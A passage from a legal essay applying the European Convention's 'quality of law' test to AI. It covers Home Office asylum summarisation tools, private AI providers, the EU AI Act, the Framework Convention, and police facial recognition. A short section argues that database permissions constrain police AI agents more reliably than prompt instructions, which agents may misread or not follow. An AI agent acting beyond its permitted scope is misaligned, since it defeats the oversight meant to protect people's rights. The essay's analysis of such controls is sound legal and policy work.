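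Open Rights Group said in a March press release, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, that the opinion opens the way to legal challenges by claimants. The group's October account of its investigation mentions no court case and calls on the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit.

### The people affected are not told

The Home Office did not tell claimants about the summarisation tool during the pilot. In answer to an information request, it said it would not tell them after the rollout either, because the tool was only an additional aid. In April two MPs asked separately whether claimants would be informed. In a reply published on Parallel Parliament, Norris said that the department did not release details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that AI had not changed this. The practice was still the same in October.

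A claimant who follows the news could learn that the tools exist, since the government has published an evaluation of them. The Home Office makes the interview transcript and recording available, but Illingworth points out that claimants may correct the record of the interview and may not see the model's summary. A claimant could request the summary under data protection law, but only after learning that it existed.

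The barristers argue that common law fairness entitles claimants to know that the department is using AI and how, and to see the output. Their case is strongest for the interview summary, because the claimant is best placed to spot what it leaves out. The Playbook also requires departments to make people aware of an AI system so that they can contest its results.

States can have good reason not to notify the targets of secret surveillance, since a warning would defeat its purpose. That reason does not apply to asylum claimants, who are not suspects. They have come forward to tell their story and want the caseworker to get it right. The department has refused to publish the prompt because of worries about security and abuse, but those worries do not justify hiding that a summary exists.

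To give notice, the Home Office could mention the tool in the booklet it already gives claimants about their application, and send them the summary with the transcript before deciding. Many claimants would need an interpreter or a lawyer to check the summary, and handling corrections would use up some of the 23 minutes. But without notice, the woman whose summary left out her brother's arrest could argue on appeal only that the caseworker had ignored page 38, because neither she nor the judge would have any reason to ask whether the model had left it out.

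## Whether the test reaches private AI companies

The Convention binds only states, so if the Home Office's summary of an asylum interview is wrong, the claimant can bring a Convention complaint against the Home Office but not against OpenAI, whose model wrote it. According to the Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for government officials, the Convention puts no direct obligations on businesses that carry out no public function, and nobody can bring a complaint against a business to the Strasbourg Court.

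The requirement would also be odd for companies. Officials may interfere with people's rights only where a rule allows it, which is why the British government lost *Malone* even though no rule prohibited what the Post Office did. A company may do anything the law does not forbid. If the quality of law test applied directly to companies, a florist would need a law authorising it to keep a list of customers' birthdays. The test therefore affects a company only through what a state does or fails to do.

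### Companies that work for the state

The police cannot avoid the test by having a private person make recordings for them. In *M.M. v Netherlands* (2003), a woman told the Dutch police that her husband's lawyer was making sexual advances to her. Officers suggested that she record his calls and connected a tape recorder to her telephone. The government argued that she was responsible for the recordings because she controlled the machine. The Strasbourg Court held that the police had made a crucial contribution to the scheme, so there was interference by a public authority. It found a violation because the police had not followed the legal rules on tapping.

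By the same reasoning, a police force that asks a chatbot company to watch one user's conversations interferes with that user's rights and needs clear rules for doing so. The position is less clear when the company reads the conversations under its own terms of service and reports the user on its own initiative. The company's reading is probably not an act of the state, but the police's storage and use of the report is, as it was with the billing records in *Malone*.

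A company can also count as a public authority. The Human Rights Act covers anyone who performs "functions of a public nature", but British judges have read that phrase narrowly. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the House of Lords decided by three to two that a private care home was not performing a public function when it looked after a resident whose place the council had arranged and largely paid for. Parliament reversed the result for care homes the next year, but the reasoning still applies elsewhere. A company that licenses a model to a benefits department almost certainly falls outside the Act. A company that decided claims from start to finish on the department's behalf would have a much weaker argument for being outside it.

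The limited reach of the quality of law test over private AI companies matters less as long as the government department using a company's model remains answerable for what the model does. But a claimant may need the company's logs to prove the case, and the test gives no direct right to them.

### What a state owes people whom a company harms

In March 1999 someone placed an advertisement on an internet dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy. It described him, linked to his web page and said he was looking for an intimate relationship with a boy of his age or older. He found out when a man emailed him to suggest a meeting. The service provider believed confidentiality rules prevented it from telling the police who had placed the advertisement, and the Finnish courts found no law that allowed them to order it to do so.

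In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), the Strasbourg Court found that Finland had violated a boy's rights under Article 8, although no official had done anything to him. Finland had a positive obligation to protect him from other people, and its legislature had not provided a framework for reconciling the confidentiality of internet services with the protection of victims. The government could not rely on a later statute, because the danger was already well known in 1999, when the events took place.

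*Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017) concerned a private employer. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, had set up a messaging account at his company's request to answer customers. The company monitored it for just over a week in 2007, produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages, and dismissed him for using its equipment for personal purposes. The Grand Chamber found a violation by eleven votes to six, because the Romanian courts had upheld the dismissal without establishing whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go, whether it had a specific reason to monitor him, or whether something less intrusive would have worked. Romania had to ensure adequate safeguards against abuse, but its courts could provide them by applying general law, without a statute on monitoring at work.

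The most demanding of the three judgments is *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), a climate change case won by an association of older Swiss women. The Strasbourg Court held that a state must set a timetable for carbon neutrality, quantify its remaining emissions, adopt intermediate targets, provide evidence of whether it is meeting them, keep them up to date and act in good time. Switzerland had critical gaps in its legislation and had missed earlier targets. The Court gave states little freedom to decide whether to commit to such aims, but much more to decide how to achieve them.

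These cases give some support to the idea that a state's duty to regulate AI companies includes a quality of law requirement. The fault in *K.U.* was a missing rule, and part of the fault in *KlimaSeniorinnen* was an incomplete one. The *Bărbulescu* questions about advance notice, limits and safeguards also resemble those judges ask about a wiretapping statute. The Council of Europe handbook interprets the case law broadly, as requiring states to provide, among other things, mandatory human rights due diligence, effective regulation and oversight throughout the life of an AI system.

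The counterargument comes from *Fadeyeva v Russia* (2005), about a woman who lived beside a steel plant. The Strasbourg Court explained that when the state itself interferes with a right, compliance with domestic law is a separate test that the government can fail outright. When someone complains that the state failed to protect them, compliance is only one factor in deciding whether the state struck a fair balance.

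In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager who had noticed growing losses installed hidden cameras above the tills and dismissed staff who were filmed stealing. Spanish law required the company to tell staff about the cameras, but it had not. The Grand Chamber still found no violation, because the suspicion of serious theft was reasonable, the filming lasted only ten days and the staff had other remedies for the lack of notice. Had the police hidden the cameras in breach of Spanish law, the state would have lost at the first step, because the interference would not have been "in accordance with the law".

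The second argument is stronger, because the Court has expressly said how it treats domestic legality in these cases. The quality of law test survives only as a minimum requirement that some enforceable rule exists and that people have a realistic way to use it. A country with a data protection statute and a regulator willing to enforce it probably meets this minimum for most private uses of AI. According to the handbook, states also have less latitude where an intimate part of private life is at stake. A companion app that stores a teenager's messages about self-harm would therefore be a better test case than a shop's stock-ordering software.

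*KlimaSeniorinnen* is hard to apply in full to frontier AI. The Court warned that climate change differs from the pollution cases it had decided before. The judgment's list of state duties depends on a quantity that scientists can measure and on broad agreement about the danger, and frontier AI has no measure equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The duties to publish evidence of compliance and to keep the rules up to date are easier to apply to AI than the duty to set a numerical target.

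British claimants would also struggle to raise this point in UK courts. Under the Human Rights Act, a public authority can act unlawfully by failing to act, but the Act excludes a failure to introduce legislation. Someone complaining that Parliament had left AI companies unregulated would probably have to go to the European Court of Human Rights.

### When a government restricts an AI service

When a government does regulate an AI company, its own measures can be subject to the test. In 2009 a Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites to stop access to one website, whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, because the authorities thought that blocking only that site was technically impossible. Ahmet Yıldırım, who had no connection to that site, lost access to his own, where he published his academic work. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012), the Strasbourg Court found a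 violation of Article 10 because the law neither tightly controlled the scope of such bans nor provided effective judicial review. In *Cengiz and Others v Turkey* (2015), three legal academics successfully challenged a ban on YouTube as users of the site.

Those judgments avoid the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the question as still debated and suggests considering, among other things, whether a person is behind the expression. But people have their own right to receive information, so a user could complain about a ban even if the model has no rights.

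Decisions made openly under published law should usually pass the test. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. The authority acted under data protection law, announced its reasons and was subject to the courts, though people can disagree about whether the order was proportionate.

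It is more doubtful whether the test reaches pressure that a government applies privately. The guidance note warns that filters built into AI tools can become censorship if their designers disregard standards on free expression. If a minister phoned a company and asked it to make its chatbot avoid a subject, the company might well agree. Users would then lose access to information without any written rule, and they might never notice.

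### The EU's rules for model providers

The EU's AI Act is the most substantial attempt to regulate the companies directly. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, give information to the authorities and to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

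The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that evaluators can get access to source code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

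The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would have to satisfy a test very like the quality of law test. The EU has not joined the Convention, but its own Charter requires limits on rights to be "provided for by law". The Act lets the Commission ask for a recall where this is "necessary and appropriate". That wording is tighter than the "expedient" that failed in *Gillan and Quinton*, but it gives little indication of how serious a problem must be. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the preferred first step, so a recall without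 warning is unlikely.

None of this does much to help someone whom a business has scored, profiled or turned away. The duties for general-purpose models require providers to give regulators and other companies information about their models. A different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses, governs whether a landlord may use a model to rank prospective tenants. Those rules cover areas such as recruitment and credit. Amendments have postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

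Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system on the high-risk list is still exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or prepares material for someone else's assessment. She considers these exceptions ambiguous. A recruiter could argue that a model that condenses CVs merely prepares them for a human reader, although the exceptions do not cover systems that profile people, and condensing a CV may come close to profiling.

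Since August, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and since 2 December the Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Anyone can also use an online complaint tool to report a provider that the AI Office supervises. The chatbot rule does not help someone whose application an AI has read without talking to them.

### The Framework Convention on AI

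The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, has also produced a separate treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join it, and the Strasbourg Court does not hear complaints about breaches of it.

Stoyanova has compared the treaty's published drafts with the final text. The first drafts applied to AI "regardless of whether" public or private actors used it. Under the final text, a state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. These can include voluntary measures, according to the non-binding explanatory report. Stoyanova concludes that the treaty gives states positive obligations concerning private AI much like those under the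 European Convention.

The negotiators also dropped a clause that would have come close to writing the quality of law test into the treaty. The first draft required states to ensure that AI in the public sector had "an appropriate legal basis" and to consider beforehand whether its use was necessary and proportionate. The second draft applied similar conditions only to interferences resulting from systems that substantially informed a decision. The final text contains neither provision. It covers systems with the "potential to interfere" with human rights and requires states to keep their use consistent with existing obligations. The negotiations were confidential, so nobody outside them knows why the clause was dropped.

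Few parties have ratified the treaty. Stoyanova found that no state had done so at the end of 2025. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In June the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no date of entry into force for the EU. The EU will implement the treaty through the AI Act and other existing EU law, so ratification adds little for companies there. The UK has signed, which commits it to much less than ratification would.

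The United States has also signed the AI treaty but is outside the European Convention, and its 2026 arrangement for frontier models shows what can happen without a quality of law test. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI later limited a release at the government's request. An October analysis published by Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*,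 that officials would not disclose how it works. American companies and users have their own constitutional protections, but a European government that limited access to models under unpublished terms would have trouble meeting the quality of law test under *Silver*, the case on unpublished prison instructions.

### One technology under two sets of rules

The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act, so British law on private AI consists mostly of data protection, equality and consumer law. Police and retailers, for example, use much the same facial recognition technology on the same streets. In *Two Cameras, Two Rules*, Page imagines someone who walks past a police van and into a supermarket, and is scanned twice within a few minutes under different rules.

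The police and retailers both need a specific ground in data protection law because they process biometric data. The police can use the technology only for law enforcement. Retailers usually rely on a public interest in preventing or detecting "unlawful acts", which include civil wrongs as well as crimes. Page notes that some retailers have used this ground to remove people who had broken the rules of the premises, and that some have admitted keeping data on "troublemakers". That category would have failed the "who" question in *Bridges*.

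| | Police van | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be on the watchlist | Categories in a published policy | People the retailer chooses, within data protection law |
| Who approves the use | A senior officer, in writing, for each deployment | The company |
| Duty to consider effects on different groups | Yes, the public sector equality duty | No, although discrimination against customers is unlawful |
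| Claim under the Human Rights Act | Yes | No |
| Main regulator | Information Commissioner, and in future the planned police watchdog | Information Commissioner |

The law places some limits on private companies that use facial recognition. In 2023 the Information Commissioner closed an investigation into Facewatch, which supplies British shops with facial recognition and shared watchlists, after the company agreed to focus on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences. In 2024 the Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop scanning the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 staff to record their attendance. A customer can also sue a shop for misuse of private information, a claim that English judges developed with Article 8 in mind. But each of these remedies comes after the company has written its own rules, and none depends on whether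 the public could have read those rules.

There are good reasons to treat the police more strictly than private companies. A security guard cannot get a warrant, and a customer who dislikes one supermarket's cameras can go to another. The second reason is weaker when many shops buy from the same supplier, because one wrong entry on a shared list can affect how someone is treated in shops across a town.

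Page proposes restricting all live facial recognition in public places to law enforcement purposes, whoever operates it. Most shops could continue, since they use it against theft, and only those looking for people for lesser reasons would have to stop. The Home Office limited its consultation to law enforcement, and the planned police legislation does not extend to retailers. The EU similarly applies its ban on live facial recognition in public places, which has exceptions, to law enforcement, while shops must comply with data protection law. Penalties under that law can still be severe. In 2021 the Spanish regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning customers to find people whom courts had banned from its stores.

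The difference is wider for a general-purpose model, because no regulator has yet gone through its uses one by one. Suppose a police force and a supermarket license the same model to watch camera footage, and both ask it which people look as if they are about to steal. In court, the force would have to show that published rules covered that question, and it would probably lose, since the question is little better than the hunches in *Gillan and Quinton*. The supermarket would have to assess the risks, tell customers in general terms what it does with their data and be ready to justify itself if the Information Commissioner asked, but it would not have to publish the question. If it emailed the clip and the model's comments to the police, the stricter rules would begin only when an officer opened the email, after the model had picked out the customer.

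## Whether the test can serve as a design standard

Judges usually apply the quality of law test long after officials have started using a system. South Wales Police first scanned crowds in May 2017, and the Court of Appeal ruled against the force in August 2020. An authority could instead apply the test before deployment, by writing rules that a court would accept and building the system so that it cannot break them. A company that the test does not bind, such as a supermarket, could do the same if it wanted customers to trust its cameras.

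A rule and a technical limit are each of little use without the other. A rule that an AI agent may search only burglary files achieves little if the agent's login opens every file. Restricting the login doesn't help the public if nobody outside the police force knows about the limit, or if an administrator can quickly remove it.

### Building legal protection into technology

In *Legal Protection by Design*, the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt explains a term she coined for building the protection of fundamental rights and the rule of law into the technology people depend on. She argues that modern law developed alongside the printing press. People can read a written rule and disagree about its meaning, so somebody has to hear the argument and decide. Software need not leave room for argument. Code can force an outcome, and a predictive system can produce one without giving reasons.

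She wants the law to make developers restore that room for argument. Outsiders must be able to test a system, for example by reading its source code, because otherwise people cannot effectively contest its results. She counts the EU AI Act's duty to keep logs as an example of legal protection by design.

Hildebrandt distinguishes this from "legal by design", in which programmers translate legal rules into code that enforces itself. She considers the idea a contradiction in terms, because legal rules need interpretation and a rule that nobody can disobey is "not law but discipline or administration". In a later position paper, she concludes that law in which a computer's output itself has legal effect "has no future in constitutional democracies".

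Whether Hildebrandt's argument counts against a system that cannot step outside its rules depends partly on whom the system constrains. If a program refuses a benefit claim and no official can overrule it, the claimant cannot contest the decision. If software prevents a police agent from opening medical records, it restrains the state, and patients have no reason to want officials to be able to override it. Hard limits on officials therefore seem compatible with Hildebrandt's aims, as long as people can still challenge where the limits lie.

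The legal scholar Karen Yeung puts more weight on institutions. In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (2019), Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna want designers of high-risk systems to consult the people affected and to test the systems throughout their life cycle. The systems would have to produce records that outside experts can audit, and an independent regulator would have powers to investigate and punish. The developer or operator would have to show the regulator that the system respects human rights, and abandon it if the threat to those rights was disproportionate. The regulator could require a licence in advance for the most sensitive systems, such as government facial recognition in public places. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) likewise gives the state and democratic institutions a crucial role in overseeing and verifying the design process.

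Hildebrandt and Yeung both address much more than the quality of law. The narrower test has an advantage for designers because it concerns rules, and an engineer can often check a system against a rule much more easily than check whether it is proportionate.

### From legal elements to requirements

The table below turns the three elements of the test into requirements for a deployment. It draws on the facial recognition cases and the eight matters the Strasbourg Court listed for bulk interception, but no court has adopted it.

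| Legal element | What the authority writes and publishes | What it builds or keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | The purpose, the standing prompts and the model version | A public page that changes whenever the live system does |
| Foreseeability: uses | A closed list of tasks that involve personal data | An interface that runs only those tasks on personal data |
| Foreseeability: people | Whose records can start a search, and how many links it may follow | A check against the case file before the search runs |
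| Foreseeability: data and places | Named databases, websites or locations | An account that opens nothing else |
| Foreseeability: change | Which changes to the model, prompts or permissions need fresh approval | A fixed version, and tests on old cases before a switch |
| Safeguards: authorisation | Who approves the deployment and each new task, with an outside body for secret or highly intrusive uses | A system that will not start without a recorded approval |
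| Safeguards: records | What the authority deletes, what it keeps and for how long | Automatic deletion, and logs that users cannot edit |
| Safeguards: audit | An independent body's right to inspect | Access for that body to the logs and the live system |
| Safeguards: notice | When and how people learn that a model has read about them | A sentence in a letter or form they already receive |
| Safeguards: remedy | Who hears complaints and what they can order | Stored outputs that a tribunal can examine |

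Authorities will resist publishing prompts, sometimes with good reason. A fraud team that published its exact instructions might help fraudsters evade detection. It could instead publish what it instructs the model to look for and show the exact wording to the auditor. An asylum department that wants a fair summary of an interview risks less by publishing its prompt.

### What software can enforce

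Database permissions constrain an AI agent more reliably than instructions in its prompt, because the agent can misread a prompt but cannot open a database that its account has no access to. Designers should therefore enforce rules through permissions wherever possible and use the prompt only for the rest. Changing the permissions should require the same approval as changing the policy. Otherwise the administrator could rewrite their own limits, a power that troubled the Strasbourg Court when officials held it in *Malone*.

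Software can easily enforce rules about model versions, databases and deletion dates. *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures* (Almada, 2023) explains why other rules are hard to translate into code. A rule of the form "if this, then that" resembles a line of a program, but a legal principle creates a duty whose content depends on the context, so a designer would have to anticipate every situation. Almada gives the example of a filter that removes hate speech from a social network, which has to distinguish hatred from parody while what society accepts changes over time.

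Software could reject a watchlist photograph that has no approved offence type attached. It could not decide whether scanning a particular street is "necessary" and "proportionate", including whether it strikes a fair balance, but it could refuse to start until an officer had recorded the reasons for thinking so.

Almada also objects that whoever turns a rule into code decides what the rule means. Suppose a policy lets an agent search the records of people "suspected of burglary", and a programmer implements this as everyone whose record contains the offence code for burglary. The agent will also search burglary victims and people the police cleared years ago. An officer who misread the policy would repeat the mistake only in their own cases, but the software would make it in every case. Such interpretations can also last a long time, because large organisations find old systems difficult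 to change and often copy their behaviour into new ones.

An authority can reduce this risk without giving up on enforcement. Before launch, a lawyer could test the software with the records of a victim, a witness and someone the police have cleared, to see whether it searches them. The policy could provide that the published text prevails if the software differs from it. Permissions could expire after a year, so that someone has to review them.

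### Existing assessments and registers

The closest existing method is in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), guidance on assessing the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors analyse the system and its context, consult the people affected where appropriate, evaluate the risks, plan how to reduce them, and repeat the review as the system changes. For each possible harm, they estimate how serious and how probable it is, how many people it would affect and for how long, and whether it could be undone.

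Two of HUDERIA's risk factors match the table well. For systems that substantially inform decisions about people's rights, the guidance recommends "built-in operational constraints" that keep the system within its intended scope. It also treats repurposing as a reason for a new assessment. Its example is face-recognition login software that somebody later uses to look for petty criminals at a concert.

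But risk and legality are different questions. HUDERIA assessors identify the legal obligations that apply to a system and take them into account, but the method does not require them to find the rule that authorises an interference or judge how precise it is. In *Bridges*, facial recognition had a negligible effect on each passer-by and was still unlawful because rules were missing. An assessor might have noticed that the police vans scanned a very large number of people, since assessors consider minor harm to many people as well as serious harm to a few. The assessor would probably have advised reducing the harm, which would not have fixed the gap in the rules.

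HUDERIA handles necessity better than the table does because it includes "zero questions" about whether to build or use a system at all, such as whether existing technology could solve the problem with less risk. A benefits department that read claimants' bank statements when payroll records would be enough could satisfy every row of the table and still have no good answer to that question. An authority should therefore start with the zero questions and turn to the table only if it still wants the system.

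HUDERIA is not binding, and the Council of Europe describes it as neither a minimum standard nor an aid to interpreting the Framework Convention. When the Council published the guidance in April 2026, it had not yet produced the detailed material on consulting affected people.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use many high-risk systems. The requirement will also cover private companies that provide public services, score people's credit or price life and health insurance. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, the risks to them, the human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must send the results to a regulator. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, including this one, to December 2027.

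The assessment's descriptions of uses and people resemble the foreseeability rows of the table. However, an organisation does not have to name its legal power in the assessment, and describing a planned use does not prohibit other uses. Public bodies must put a summary in an EU database, but the public cannot see the entries for policing, migration and border control, where the quality of law matters most. With general-purpose systems, staff might also start using an ordinary office assistant for a high-risk task without anyone noticing that the duty had arisen.

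The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools in a public register. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to use it for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal directly with the public. Police forces can use it voluntarily. Each record includes the tool's purpose, the team responsible, the data, the human role in decisions and the risks.

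These records help with accessibility, but they share a weakness the Court of Appeal found in South Wales Police's impact assessment, which described what the force did without limiting what it could do. The government could improve them cheaply by adding a field for prohibited uses and declaring that departments must follow their own records. A claimant could then rely on the record, as they could on any published policy.

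### Documents that AI companies publish

Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec". Both documents describe how a model should weigh instructions from the company, its business customers and users, and what the model should refuse to do. They disclose far more about a model's intended behaviour than the Home Office has disclosed about its asylum prompt.

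A state could not rely on either document as the law that permits an interference. The Strasbourg Court accepted a hospital's own policy on isolating patients in *Munjaz*, so law in the Convention sense can include an institution's policy. But in *Catt*, Lord Sumption required such a policy to operate within a legal framework and be effectively enforceable. A company's document about its model gives no public power to anyone. If a detective used the model to search someone's messages in a way the document discouraged, the person whose messages were searched would have no obvious way to enforce the document.

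The company can also change its document at any time. The Met can replace its facial recognition policy, but it must generally follow the current one until then, and a court can review the replacement. A company has no such duty to the public. It might be liable for misleading its customers, but these don't include a person whose file a caseworker has given to the model.

The content of these documents is also unsuitable, because it concerns a model's general conduct and does not determine whose records a police force may search. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Anthropic's constitution mostly favours good judgment over fixed rules. That may well produce a better model, but foreseeability requires rules that limit the discretion of whoever exercises a power. Both companies also acknowledge that their training is imperfect, so a model may not behave as its document describes.

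Yeung and colleagues generally distrust voluntary codes, because companies under strong commercial pressure have good reason to break them. They cite the American nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 as a rare example of effective self-regulation. Its members formed a "community of shared fate", in which one operator's accident could ruin the others. AI developers may come to see themselves the same way, but a member of the public could not enforce the developers' shared interests in court.

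A public authority could still use a company's document by naming a dated version in its own policy and requiring the supplier, by contract, to give notice of any change. The authority's policy would then be the law, and a new version of the document would trigger the re-approval in the table. The authority would also have to run its own tests, because the supplier might change the model without changing the document.

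### The South Wales and London policies

Applied to the two British facial recognition policies, the table gives the same overall results as the courts.

| Row | South Wales Police, 2017 to 2019 | Metropolitan Police, from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Weak. A written reason for each deployment, but any policing purpose would do | Pass. Three use cases |
| People | Fail. A catch-all category for intelligence purposes | Pass, although some categories apply at every hotspot |
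| Places | Fail. No rule | Pass. Each use case has its own rule |
| Records | Fail. The software deleted unmatched faces, but the rules did not require it | Pass. The policy requires deletion |
| Authorisation | Internal | Internal, in writing, with reasons |
| Audit | Weak | Weak. No regulator can enforce the surveillance camera code |

South Wales fails mainly on the people and places rows, which correspond to the "who" and "where" questions in *Bridges*, while the Met passes both. According to *Lessons For AI Use By Public Authorities In Divisional Court's Decision* (2026), a note on *Thompson and Carlo* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the Met's rules on who, why and where interlock, and a deployment has to satisfy all of them.

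This agreement proves little, because the table takes those two rows from *Bridges*. SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system, is a fairer test. Its legislation would have passed the data row, but its secret risk model would have failed on accessibility and audit, which were among the Dutch court's main criticisms. *Gallagher*, on criminal records, shows a limit of the table, because rules that would pass every foreseeability row were still partly disproportionate.

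The table sets a stricter standard for audit than the High Court, which upheld the Met's policy even though it fell short of that standard. An authority that planned only for English courts could therefore accept weak audit arrangements, but it would be taking a risk in Strasbourg, where the judges in *Glukhin* looked for supervision as well as clear rules.

The South Wales case is also the best argument for designing software and rules together. No program could check whether a photograph belonged in the force's catch-all category, because the category had no criteria. If the watchlist software had required a testable reason for each entry, the force would have discovered the lack of criteria before its first deployment.

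Difficulty in coding a rule is only a warning sign, though. The Met's phrase "operational experience as to future criminality" is also hard to code, but the High Court accepted it because of the rules around it.

### Courts decide later, and in context

A court will not approve a design in advance. In *Thompson and Carlo*, the judges refused to consider how facial recognition might develop, because the claim concerned only whether the policy in front of them was lawful at that time. The required precision also depends on how intrusive the court thinks the tool is, so an authority could follow every row of the table and still lose.

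People who design dangerous equipment have worked under similar uncertainty for decades. Yeung and colleagues take the "safety case" as their model, which regulators use in fields such as offshore oil drilling. The operator identifies the major hazards, chooses controls and has to persuade a competent regulator that they are good enough. It also has a general duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable to control hazards, so a completed form is no defence if the analysis behind it was poor. Courts have applied that duty in many cases, so operators know roughly what it requires.

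The table could likewise be good evidence of legality without guaranteeing it. For now it would give a designer less certainty than a safety case, because British courts have decided two cases on live facial recognition by the police and none on police use of language models. A force that is unsure how intrusive a court would find its model should work from the higher estimate.

### Paper compliance and the legal minimum

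An authority could fill in every row of the table without changing how it operates. A ministry, for example, could publish its prompts and model versions and keep perfect logs that nobody reads. Koulu makes a related criticism of EU data protection law, which expects designers to build in transparency. In *Crafting Digital Transparency*, Koulu argues that this "transparency by design" does not exert meaningful control.

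Judges can look beyond written safeguards to whether they work in practice. The Strasbourg Court insists that Convention rights be practical and effective, and the Council of Europe applies that principle to AI. In *Gillan and Quinton*, the time limit on search authorisations was a weak safeguard because the police kept renewing them. Litigation is slow, and a regulator could discover such a problem sooner. Under a safety case, the regulator's main job is to check that the controls work, however good the documents are.

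Software permissions make this check easier. An auditor could ask a police agent to do 50 things its rules don't allow, such as opening a medical file. If the database enforces the rules, all 50 attempts should fail, and a single success would show that the control is broken. If the only barrier is an instruction in the prompt, 50 refusals show with 95% confidence just that the agent would comply with fewer than about 6% of such requests, which is far too weak a guarantee for a system that handles thousands of cases a year.

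Yeung and colleagues cite the engineer Nancy Leveson's concern that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, since people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A police force that had to argue that its rules were adequate would face the same temptation. The auditor should therefore be an outsider who is trying to find a breach. The standards body that JUSTICE proposes for police AI, which would have a citizens' panel or assembly, could take on this work.

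A published checklist could also lead a police force that passed every row to treat further limits as unnecessary. The Convention sets only a minimum, since Article 53 preserves any stronger protection in national law. The table leaves out accuracy and bias, so an authority that treated it as complete could repeat South Wales Police's failure to check its software for bias.

Still, many deployments do not meet the minimum, and meeting it would improve them considerably. On the published record, for example, the Home Office's asylum summarisation tool would fail on accessibility and notice.

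### Whether a list of uses defeats the purpose

An organisation buys a general-purpose model partly because it cannot predict everything staff will want to do with it. Gikay, writing about legislation for police technology, thinks an exhaustive or stable list of uses is often difficult to produce in a rapidly changing field. He would put a general principle in the Act that covers comparable new uses. A closed list of uses for a language model looks even harder to maintain.

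The list can be short, because the test applies only to interferences with rights. A police officer who asks a model to explain a statute, improve a press release about road closures or turn crime totals into a chart interferes with nobody's rights, so the force can leave these uses as open as it likes. The list has to cover only tasks that involve information about people, such as translating a suspect's messages, transcribing an interview or compiling a chronology from a case file. A dozen entries might cover most of an investigator's needs.

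The model's generality also remains useful, because the list would delay new uses without ruling them out. To add a thirteenth task, the force would need to write the rule, test the task on old cases and obtain approval, which might take two weeks. Adding a task to conventional software could require a new contract and a year of work.

Two weeks is too long to wait if a child is missing. The policy could let a senior officer approve an unlisted task for one investigation and for 48 hours, if the officer sends written reasons to the auditor the same day. To prevent officers from renewing such exceptions indefinitely, the policy could also require the force to add a task to the list or stop using AI for it after the third exception for the same kind of task.

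The list would still rule out asking whether anything in a person's records looks suspicious, and some investigators want a model mainly for such questions, because it can notice what nobody thought to look for. Rewording the list cannot solve this, because a rule that allows such questions gives the public almost no indication of when the police will use the power. Parliament could decide that the benefit justifies the power in some cases, such as terrorism, and confine it to material that the police have lawfully seized in one investigation, with a judge's approval. A police force that wanted more would have to explain publicly why it needed to search people's records without knowing what it was looking for.
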